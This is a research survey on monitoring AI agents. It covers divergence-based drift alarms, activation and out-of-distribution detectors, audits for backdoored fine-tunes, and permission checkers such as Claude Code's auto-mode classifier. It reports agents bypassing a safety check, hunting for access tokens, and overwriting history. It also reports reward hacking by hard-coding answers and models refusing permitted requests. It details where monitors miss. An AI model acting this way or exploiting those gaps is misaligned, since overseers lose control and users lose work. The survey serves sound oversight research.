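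Human judgment is another option when no good reference exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes correcting the proxy with people's preferences between pairs of runs, typically one from the reference and one from an agent trained on the proxy. The reference is used for comparison, and the agent is free to move far from it. On benchmarks based on Pan and colleagues' tasks, this method matched or beat the alternatives tested, but a statistical model, not people, supplied the preferences.

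### From known cases to alarm rates

Simulations can test whether a distance ranks known good and bad policies correctly, but they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would raise false alarms in open-ended work. Polynomaly has only 36 acceptable policies across its five tasks. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. Precision is also inflated because about half of the benchmark's policies are problematic. On the COVID task, the range detector's best threshold gives a precision of 86%, but with the same error rates and one problematic policy in a hundred, precision would be about 7%.

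Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report catching 81.7% of reward hacking with 78.4% precision across 15 simulated environments. Two of their six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, so a company couldn't use them outside a simulator without first measuring that objective.

The harmless cases in simulation are also much less varied than those in real work. A simulated driver faces the same merge in every run, while the coding agent may get 50 different tasks a day, with new tools and instructions. Each of these gives it new ways to differ harmlessly from version 1, and no simulator lists them.

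## Experiments with language models that have changed

A language model can change in far more ways than a simulated driver. To control the change, researchers usually fine-tune the models themselves. They use the model before fine-tuning as the reference, train some copies towards harmful behaviour and others towards harmless behaviour, and check whether a measure of difference from the reference is higher for the harmful copies. How well such a test predicts false alarms depends on which harmless changes it includes.

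### Two directions of KL divergence

KL(P‖Q), the divergence used so far, averages over the new model's outputs. Researchers often call it the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the reference's outputs. A company could estimate it from version 1's old logs alone, by calculating how likely version 2 would be to produce the logged outputs.

Unfortunately, old logs contain few examples of new behaviour. Suppose version 2 of the coding agent behaves like version 1 in 95% of runs, and in the other 5% it hard-codes the answers that the tests expect, which version 1 does once in a million runs. Then

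reverse KL ≈ 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.000001) + 0.95 · ln(0.95) ≈ 0.49 nats

forward KL ≈ −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats

If version 1 hard-codes answers only once in a billion runs, the reverse KL rises to 0.84 nats and the forward KL stays at 0.05. The forward KL reflects only the 5% drop in the probability of ordinary behaviour, regardless of where that probability went.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model gains a new mode, meaning a cluster of similar outputs that the reference hardly ever produces, the forward KL is at most −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the new mode's share of the probability. The reverse KL has no upper limit and grows as the mode gets rarer under the reference. When a model stops producing one of the reference's modes, the forward KL is the larger of the two. In a simulation where the reference had two modes and the new policy kept only one, the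 forward KL was 8.31 and the reverse KL was 0.689.

### An alarm under benign drift

Li and colleagues then ask which direction still reveals a new mode when the rest of the behaviour has drifted harmlessly. They use normal distributions in place of language models. The reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the changed policy, the main curve shifts by δ to represent benign drift, and a small share of outputs moves to a second curve centred at 6 to represent a hack. The table gives the scores, estimated from 2,048 samples, for a hack that makes up 5% of outputs.

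| Benign drift δ | Forward KL without hack | Forward KL with hack | Reverse KL without hack | Reverse KL with hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.819 |
| 1.0 | 0.477 | 0.528 | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 2.051 | 2.000 | 2.624 |

The hack always adds about 0.05 to the forward KL, an increase that soon becomes indistinguishable from noise as the drift grows. It adds 0.6 to 0.7 to the reverse KL. Li and colleagues count an alarm when the hack raises the score by at least five standard errors. Over a grid of drift sizes and hack shares, the forward KL produced alarms in 22% of the grid and the reverse KL in 63%.

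These percentages assume that the amount of benign drift is known in advance, because each comparison is with a policy that has the same drift and no hack. In real monitoring it would not be known, and a fixed threshold of 0.7 nats would catch the hack at a drift of 0.3 but also flag a harmless policy with a drift of 2.

Subtracting the forward KL from the reverse KL removes much of this problem. Drift raises both equally, so the difference is about zero without the hack and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But Li and colleagues modelled only a shift in location, and they note that a change in how varied the outputs are would also make the two KLs differ. An agent that used to try different fixes for a bug and then learned to fix it reliably would become less varied. A useful new skill could also add a new mode, which the formulas can't distinguish from a hack.

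### Training for correct answers and for shortcuts

The same paper reports measurements on real models, where the harmless change is an improvement. Li and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen3 models for 300 steps, each copy on a single reward. Some copies were rewarded for correct answers and others for a side result: answers under 200 tokens, negative answers to maths problems, programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, or programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table gives the reverse KL per token, with the model before training as the reference.

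| Side result rewarded | Qwen3-1.7B, correctness | Qwen3-1.7B, side result | Qwen3-4B, correctness | Qwen3-4B, side result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths answers | 0.29 | 3.47 | 1.01 | 4.18 |
| Negative maths answers | 0.18 | 4.25 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Fast programs | 0.069 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.69 |
| Programs that exit at once | 0.069 | 1.11 | 0.040 | 0.82 |

In all eight pairs, the copy trained for the side result moved further than the copy trained for correctness. Forward KL ranked the copies less reliably. For short answers on Qwen3-4B, it was 0.15 for the shortcut and 0.68 for correctness, which is the wrong order.

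Training for correctness produced a real gain in ability, raising the share of maths problems solved within four attempts from 7.6% to 63.4% in longer runs with Qwen3-4B. This makes the experiment one of the best available tests of the question. The results are encouraging for comparisons within one task, but less so across tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the model that had learned to solve maths problems scored 1.01, higher than both program shortcuts, so any threshold that caught those shortcuts would also have flagged the maths model. Subtracting the forward KL doesn't help, because the difference is still higher for the maths model (0.33) than for the program shortcuts (0.31 and 0.32). On Qwen3-1.7B, a single threshold between 0.29 and 0.82 would have worked for every pair. The paper gives no false positive rate.

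The ranking also depends on dividing divergence by the number of tokens. In the longer runs, the bare answers that earned the brevity reward had about nine tokens, while answers from the model trained for correctness had about 310. At these lengths, the totals on Qwen3-4B would be roughly 38 nats per answer for the shortcut and 310 for correctness, which would reverse the order. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher was a reason to add up divergence over a whole run, but doing so here would make the improvement look far more suspicious than the shortcut.

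Li and colleagues use the per-token scores to choose one reward as an anchor. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward, measure each copy's reverse KL from the original model on 256 new prompts, and choose the reward whose copy has the lowest value. They then discard the copies and train the original model again, giving credit for the other rewards only when an answer also earns the anchor reward. The procedure chose correctness as the anchor in every setting. When the other reward was for brevity, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards counted equally.

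The choice depends on the assumption that at least one reward has no shortcut that the original model almost never takes, and Li and colleagues say that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants. In their simplest model, the drift of a fully trained copy is −ln of the probability that the original gave to the winning behaviour. If the original solved a problem once in a million attempts and took a shortcut once in 10,000, the drift would be 13.8 nats for the solution and 9.2 for the shortcut, and the procedure would favour the shortcut, which is another instance of the weak-reference problem.

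### Distance along a known direction

KL divergence can track a failure rate closely when someone already knows the direction of the failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a security task in which the language model Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever they contain. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information.

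The researchers fine-tuned six versions of the model, three towards the secure code and three towards the failure. Fine-tuning shifts the log-probability of each possible next token, and they multiplied these shifts by various amounts to get a family of models. Multiplying by more than one strengthens the effect of the training, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. For each of the six versions, they changed the multiplier in the direction that made failures more common. The failure rate varied by a factor of about 10,000, and it followed roughly the same curve in all six cases when plotted against the KL divergence from the original model.

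A standard identity shows why this can't be turned into a general alarm. Let q be the original model's failure rate and p the changed model's. Then

KL = d(p, q) + p · K₁ + (1 − p) · K₀

where d(p, q) is the divergence of the single yes-or-no fact of failure, K₁ is the change among failing outputs, and K₀ is the change among sound ones. If failures rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the first term is 0.60 nats. A model that fails as rarely as before but writes its sound code in a different style can also be 0.60 nats away, all of it from K₀. And if training removes the failures altogether, the first term is only 0.0001 nats, so the most welcome change possible barely registers.

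The six curves matched because the researchers chose the direction for each one. If they had moved a secure version the other way, its distance from the original would also have grown, but its failures would have become rarer. The comparison included no unrelated harmless change and no alarm threshold, so it produced no false positive rate.

The method can instead estimate the rate of a failure that a company has already defined. The company makes the failure common, counts it under those conditions, and extrapolates back to the rate in normal use. With 1,024 labelled outputs per measurement and a larger unlabelled scan, Reichherzer and colleagues came within a factor of three of directly counted rates in 37 of 41 cases. Some of those rates were only a few failures in 100,000 outputs, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs to count directly. Of the other four estimates, one was about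 an eighth of the counted rate and another was five times it. The tests covered one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method works only if the fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs.

### Unusual activations

Some monitors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as detecting outputs produced by internal mechanisms that the model does not use on a set of trusted inputs. The reference here is the same model doing work that somebody has checked.

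Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to activations from a trusted set of prompts, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. They then tested whether the detectors gave higher scores to Bob-type prompts than to Alice-type prompts, using hard questions and names that were not in the trusted set. A common detector measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average trusted activation, adjusted for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction.

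The harmless variation therefore consisted of harder questions and new names. The table gives the probability that a Bob-type prompt scored higher than an Alice-type one, first averaged over the detectors and then for the best detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 86–96% | 98–100% | 89–97% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
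| Hemisphere of a city | 80% | 95% | 52% | 58% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 74% | 96% | 53% | 56% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| Science questions | 52% | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Three of the poor results on Llama are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks. It did learn this on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly. The population and science tasks also had an accidental shift in the answers, which were almost all "true" for the easy questions and almost all "false" for the hard ones. A harmless shift like this is a fair test of a monitor, though this one was more extreme than Johnston and colleagues intended.

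On modular addition, Mistral had hardly learned the faulty rule, yet the best detector separated the two groups of names almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (83%) than on those where they would differ (79%). This detector seems to respond to the kind of prompt at least as much as to the faulty reasoning. A company that used it on a coding agent might get alarms whenever a new team started sending requests.

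Johnston and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. The best average for a detector that used only trusted examples was about 85%, on Mistral. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of Alice-type prompts would catch only about 20% of Bob-type prompts.

### Unusual conversations

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed false positive rate. Its benchmark, MOOD, tests whether monitors can catch kinds of harm they were never trained on. Existing monitors were already trained on most known harms, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations that left out seven kinds. The seven test sets contain jailbreaks, false reports about tools that failed or didn't exist, tool use hidden from the user, insecure code,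 scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues added two measures of unusualness to its score. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations from those on safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text badly. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They translated safe conversations into Swahili to test the monitors on harmless but unusual text. The table gives the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

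| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught, average of seven sets | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The unusualness detectors helped most with jailbreaks, where using both raised the share caught from 46.3% to 70.0%. They hardly helped with insecure code, where the guard alone caught none and the best combination caught 1.8%. Adding the detectors still improved monitoring with little extra compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen monitor with both detectors caught 36.7% of the harmful conversations, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

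The detector adds more false alarms when more of the harmless traffic is unusual. If 1% of a company's harmless conversations were as unusual to the monitor as the Swahili ones, the guard with the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 2% of all harmless conversations instead of 1%. But the company could reach 2% by lowering the guard's threshold, and the guard alone would then catch 44.1%, almost the same as the combination.

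Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut the false positive rate to 7.6% without reducing the average share of harm caught. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have verified that the cases are harmless. That is plausible for a language, which stays the same after someone has checked it, but an agent that keeps improving would keep producing new kinds of unusual work, and someone would have to verify each kind. The benchmark also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard's perfect record on Swahili could mean either that it classifies the language correctly or that it never flags it.

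### When the training data was harmless

Fine-tuning allows a more direct comparison between an old model and a new one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate fine-tuned GPT models and give each a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight models had harmful training, which included teaching them hidden ciphers and back doors. Five had ordinary training, which included a protein task and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Claude could question both the fine-tuned model and the original.

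With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of ordinary models, the auditor caught 1.4% of harmful cases when it could only question the two models. It caught 56.2% when it could also read the training data, run code and design tests around what it found. Most attacks stayed hidden until someone used the right cipher or trigger, so comparing answers to ordinary questions revealed almost nothing. The extra tools also raised the risk scores of some ordinary models. Egler and colleagues attribute part of this to real weaknesses that the harmless training had accidentally caused, and it's debatable whether an alarm about such a weakness is false.

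*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data and found that one complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models that had become less likely to refuse, the internal representations of requests had moved by a median of 0.54 times the original distance between those of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.31 in models that still refused. All 138 models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, so a monitor that checked only for this ability would have missed the change in behaviour.

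Distance from the original model can be more informative when it is measured on selected prompts. *DataShield* (2026) measured KL divergence only on harmful requests, and found that models fine-tuned on low-risk harmless data stayed very close to the original on those requests. A model that has become better at programming has no need to answer a request for a weapon differently, so a change in that answer is more suspicious than a change in its code. Selecting the prompts requires a judgment about what is harmful, and the test would miss a back door that appears only in ordinary code.

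*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports a much cleaner separation. Its method compares activations before and after fine-tuning and filters out features linked to writing style. It perfectly separated models trained on harmful medical advice from clean ones, even when only 1% of the training examples contained such advice. Models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens scored no higher than clean ones. The main tests used a model with half a billion parameters, and neither the persona training nor the random-token training made the model better at anything.

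### Whether the harmless cases resembled better models

| Experiment | Reference | Harmless variation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, training runs | Model before training | Learning to solve more problems | Not reported |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Model before fine-tuning | None unrelated to the failure | Not applicable |
| Johnston and colleagues | Same model on easy, trusted questions | Harder questions, new names | Not reported |
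| Feng and colleagues | Safe training conversations | Translation into Swahili | 1% of ordinary conversations; up to 98.4% of Swahili ones |
| Egler and colleagues | Model before fine-tuning | Five ordinary fine-tunes | 1% of audits |
| Parekh | Model before fine-tuning | Legal persona, random tokens | Below 2.5% of clean models, by choice of threshold |

Only the training runs of Li and colleagues compare harm with a large, measured gain in ability. In those runs, distance separated harm from the gain in ability within each task, but it failed on one of the two models when a single threshold had to cover both maths and programming. The protein and Kashmiri fine-tunes are the next closest, because they were meant to teach the model something. Swahili, new names and a legal persona change how the input or output looks. A monitor can learn from examples to ignore each of these changes, but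 this is harder with a skill that nobody has seen yet.

The separation was best where the researchers had supplied some knowledge of the harm: a known failure, a set of harmful prompts, or the training data behind an attack. The audits by Harris and colleagues and by Richter and colleagues also used such knowledge, since they specified a reward or a behaviour in advance.

None of these experiments can establish a low false positive rate per model. The 100 audits of ordinary models in Egler and colleagues' study covered only five models. Even if an auditor cleared all five in every audit, its true false positive rate on harmless upgrades could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 harmless upgrades with no false alarms, including some that made models much more capable.

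## Experiments on checking what an agent was permitted to do

A company can check each action against what the user authorised, instead of comparing the agent with a trusted model. A new algorithm then passes if the agent was allowed to edit the repository, however unlikely version 1 was to write it. If version 2 pushes its work straight to the live website without permission, that action fails, even if version 1 did the same every week for teams that allowed it.

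*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the classical rule that an action is authorised if the session's list of permissions covers it and the content that caused it came from a trusted source. Applying this rule requires judging who may ask for what and on which objects, but not what the agent's motives were. Deleting a colleague's files is out of scope whether the agent made a mistake or meant harm. In principle, a more capable agent causes no extra alarms as long as it stays within its permissions, but the checker is usually another language model, which can misapply the permissions or not know them.

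### Steps that serve the task

*When Actions Go Off-Task* tests a broad version of this standard on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its three conditions, listed earlier, concern an action's purpose, consequences and relevance to the task. The definition allows inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful steps if they are a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal. To decide whether an attempt was genuine, annotators only had to judge whether the action could plausibly help, not what the agent's motive was, and they gave the agent the benefit of the doubt.

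They labelled 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 broke one of the conditions. The study's detector quickly approves obviously relevant actions and examines the rest more closely, predicting what each would do. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying model, its precision was 89.9% and it caught 76.8% of the violations, so it flagged about 6.8% of the actions that broke no condition. Two older methods had precisions between 47% and 61%. Flagging every action would have given 44%. If only 1% of actions were violations, the new detector's precision would fall to about 10%.

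The detector caught about 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions planted on the screen, 74% of those that did accidental harm, and 68% of those that were merely irrelevant, which usually come with no suspicious text.

On ordinary tasks without attacks, a version of the detector using GPT-5.1 Instant flagged 15.9% of steps. Nobody labelled these steps, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The agents could revise a flagged action and continue, and their success rates changed little. With the detector, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, and that of OpenAI's agent rose from 26.0% to 30.7%. The rates without the detector came from a public leaderboard, so the comparison is rough. This alarm rate may be tolerable if each alarm only makes the agent try again, but a human reviewer would have had to handle an alarm about every six steps.

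One false alarm came from defining the task too narrowly. The user wanted to copy a code repository, and the agent closed the file manager, which it didn't need, before opening a terminal. The detector flagged closing the file manager because it didn't advance the task. A more capable agent might take more steps that the detector can't connect to the task, but the study doesn't test how false alarms change with the agent's ability.

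### Tasks with ambiguous permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) uses a narrower standard, which is whether the user allowed the agent to change each object that it changed. The paper tests the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands so that the user doesn't have to. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks, made by wording each of four jobs, including deleting old branches and restarting services, in 32 ways. The wordings vary how specific the request is, how many objects an action could affect, and whether they are in a low-risk or high-risk environment.

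The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model judged them against an answer key listing the permitted objects, and a human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Permitted: allowed | Permitted: blocked | Not permitted: allowed | Not permitted: blocked | False positive rate per action | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 89 | 22 | 115 | 27 | 19.8% | 81.0% |
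| 160 that the classifier checked | 47 | 22 | 64 | 27 | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 93 file edits that it didn't check | 42 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check because people can review the edits later. In the benchmark, some of those files kept records of running jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited these files instead, so part of the high miss rate comes from actions that the classifier never checked.

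The classifier blocked 32% of the permitted actions it saw and 30% of the unpermitted ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether the user had permitted the action. The classifier responded more to the stakes. Moving the same tasks to a high-risk environment raised the false positive rate from 9.2% to 34.8% but lowered the miss rate only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

These rates are far worse than the 0.4% and 17% that Anthropic reports for its own traffic, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. In ordinary work, most permitted actions are far from the limit of the agent's permission, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts a user's old job beside a colleague's almost identical one. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 32% of permitted actions near the limit and 0.1% of all others. If 1% of the traffic is near the limit, its overall false positive rate is about 0.4%.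 The same classifier could therefore produce both figures, and a company that often gives its agent vague instructions should expect a rate between the two.

### Stating the permission

A high miss rate could mean that the checker reasons badly or that it doesn't know the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks to separate these explanations. They recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership.

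Stronger checking models didn't solve this. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's checker missed 10 of 24 with its usual model and one with a stronger model, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the stronger model raised Claude Code's false blocks from 23 to 134.

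The researchers then stated in each request what the agent was allowed to do. For example, it could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and component. They showed the checkers the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
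|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell in all three products, though the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Moving an alarm threshold would have lowered one rate and raised the other. If 1% of actions were out of scope, Claude Code's rates would give a precision of 0.8% with the original requests and 32% with the scope stated. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on one false block among 52 permitted actions, and the actual rate of false blocks could be as high as 9%.

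The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues didn't test the partial or mistaken statements that a busy engineer would be more likely to write.

A checker also needs to know what an action affects, but knowing that a job belongs to a colleague, for example, helps only if the checker also knows that colleagues' jobs are off limits. In a procedure that the researchers ran with several models, adding tool outputs and details such as each object's owner only changed the miss rate from 58% to 59%. Stating the scope alone reduced it to 9%, and providing both the scope and these details reduced it to 1%.

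Some errors remained because the checker judged actions by their likely damage rather than by whether they were authorised. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of these cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

General rules written in advance can have a similar effect. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested checkers on 2,643 synthetic actions against rules about hazards such as permanently deleting data. One checker, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of the hazards with one-sentence rules but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. With examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, it caught 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. On scenarios written later, interruptions fell from 25.0% to 6.7%. Beno's company sells a product that uses such rules, and the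 added examples stated boundaries that the labellers had also used, so these results may be better than a customer's own rules would achieve.

### One operation, four permissions

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, keep the operation fixed within each scenario so that a checker can't do well just by learning which operations are usually forbidden. Each of their 50 scenarios has two contexts that permit the operation and two that forbid it. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A score based on the operation alone would be the same in all four contexts.

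On 160 test cases, two of the eight checkers made no mistakes. Three others each allowed six to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and wrongly denied eight to 15 of the 80 permitted ones. A refund looks equally harmless with or without permission, and a model trained to detect unsafe content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations along with all 80 permitted ones.

The same study used another 1,215 requests based on formal access policies. The table shows the error rates of three checkers and of two pairs in which both checkers had to approve a request.

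| Checker | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0% | 23.6% |

Adding Safeguard to the larger Qwen model prevented one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests. The correct answers came from software that applies the formal policies exactly. A company whose permissions are written as formal policies could use that software and avoid both kinds of error, provided the policies are right.

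A broken checker can also have a low miss rate if it blocks most operations. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed written review, it failed to give a usable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and each failure blocked the operation. Only one or two of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones did. Forcing the model to answer in a valid format let 68 or 69 permitted operations through, along with zero to six forbidden ones across three runs.

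*SudoBench* tests whether an agent can judge its own authority. It has 135 pairs of identical requests, one made with permission and one without. Ten models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs when they couldn't see the difference, and in 49% when they had a list of permissions and a verified author for each document. Even then, they failed to complete 37% of the permitted requests, most often saying that the data were sensitive. An external check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the score only to 63%, because it can't make an agent do permitted work.

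### When the user has not stated the limits

One objection to checking permission is that users rarely state its full scope. An engineer who writes "clean up the old branches" may not have thought about a colleague's branches. The checker would still have to infer an intention, but the user's instead of the agent's.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that agents find this inference hard. They wrote 2,208 requests for 69 kinds of server and software maintenance, varying the wording but keeping the correct action the same. In runs where the agent acted, it did exactly what the user intended 67.9% of the time when the request named one exact target, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was described most vaguely. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may occasionally choose a defensible action that their answer key doesn't accept. If the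 user never decided where the limit was, both the answer key and the error rates based on it are guesses.

The user's intention is still easier to establish than the agent's, because an agent with a hidden aim would have a reason to lie about it. The company can ask the user, who normally has no such reason, and save the answer as a rule for later tasks. When Yang and colleagues gave the scope statements to the agents themselves, none of the three products proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 reruns. For Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

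But asking takes the user's time, and an agent has to notice that it should ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked a question in between 1.7% of runs (with DeepSeek-v4) and 44.5% (Claude Code with Haiku 4.5). They asked more often when the target was vague, but greater potential damage made little difference. A company that uses questions to avoid false alarms would have to count unnecessary questions as interruptions too. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many questions their approach would require.

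A user who explicitly requests a command may not have authorised all of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent ran the requested command, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a requested database update also deleted three tables. The study's own checker used a report of each command's effects and blocked both commands. The agent then copied the source files itself in the first case, and in the second it backed up the database and ran only the update.

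## Records from monitors of deployed AI agents

The permission tests focused on doubtful cases, but nearly everything a coding agent does in ordinary use is harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor deployed agents and have published some of the results. Both companies use language models to judge an agent's actions by their content and by what the user allowed, without comparing the agent to a reference policy.

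### Two stages of checking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the design of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Edits inside the project folder and safe tools such as file search skip the classifier, but it checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The second stage can cancel a block but never add one, so it can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate.

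| Stages used | Blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from the everyday work of Anthropic's employees, and the second stage cut the number of blocks from about 850 to 40. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in a million actions the first stage alone would stop 934 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about 85,000 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 830 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, raising precision from 1.1% to 17%. The second stage would prevent about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, precision with both stages would be 2%.

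The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. The classifier missed nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier is more likely to miss the actions that people overlook, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

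If many of the 10,000 calls were file searches or other calls that skip the classifier, its false positive rate on the calls it checks is above 0.4%. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the calls were harmless, and a few of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

### Agents that are trying to help

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in a file it read, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier blocks the action in all four cases and doesn't have to work out which reason applies. Anthropic wrote that it wasn't seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice, and it tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes.

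An overeager agent understands what the user wants but does more than the user would approve of. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent that hit a login error started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and every step looks like competent troubleshooting. A new version may also be better at its job partly because it is more persistent in this way.

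In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrote the branch's history. The classifier counted the request as consent to the overwrite. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

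The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check, and removes tool outputs because they could contain planted instructions. When the researchers put both back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When they removed the user's messages too, leaving only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but raised more false alarms, blocking things the user had plainly asked for.

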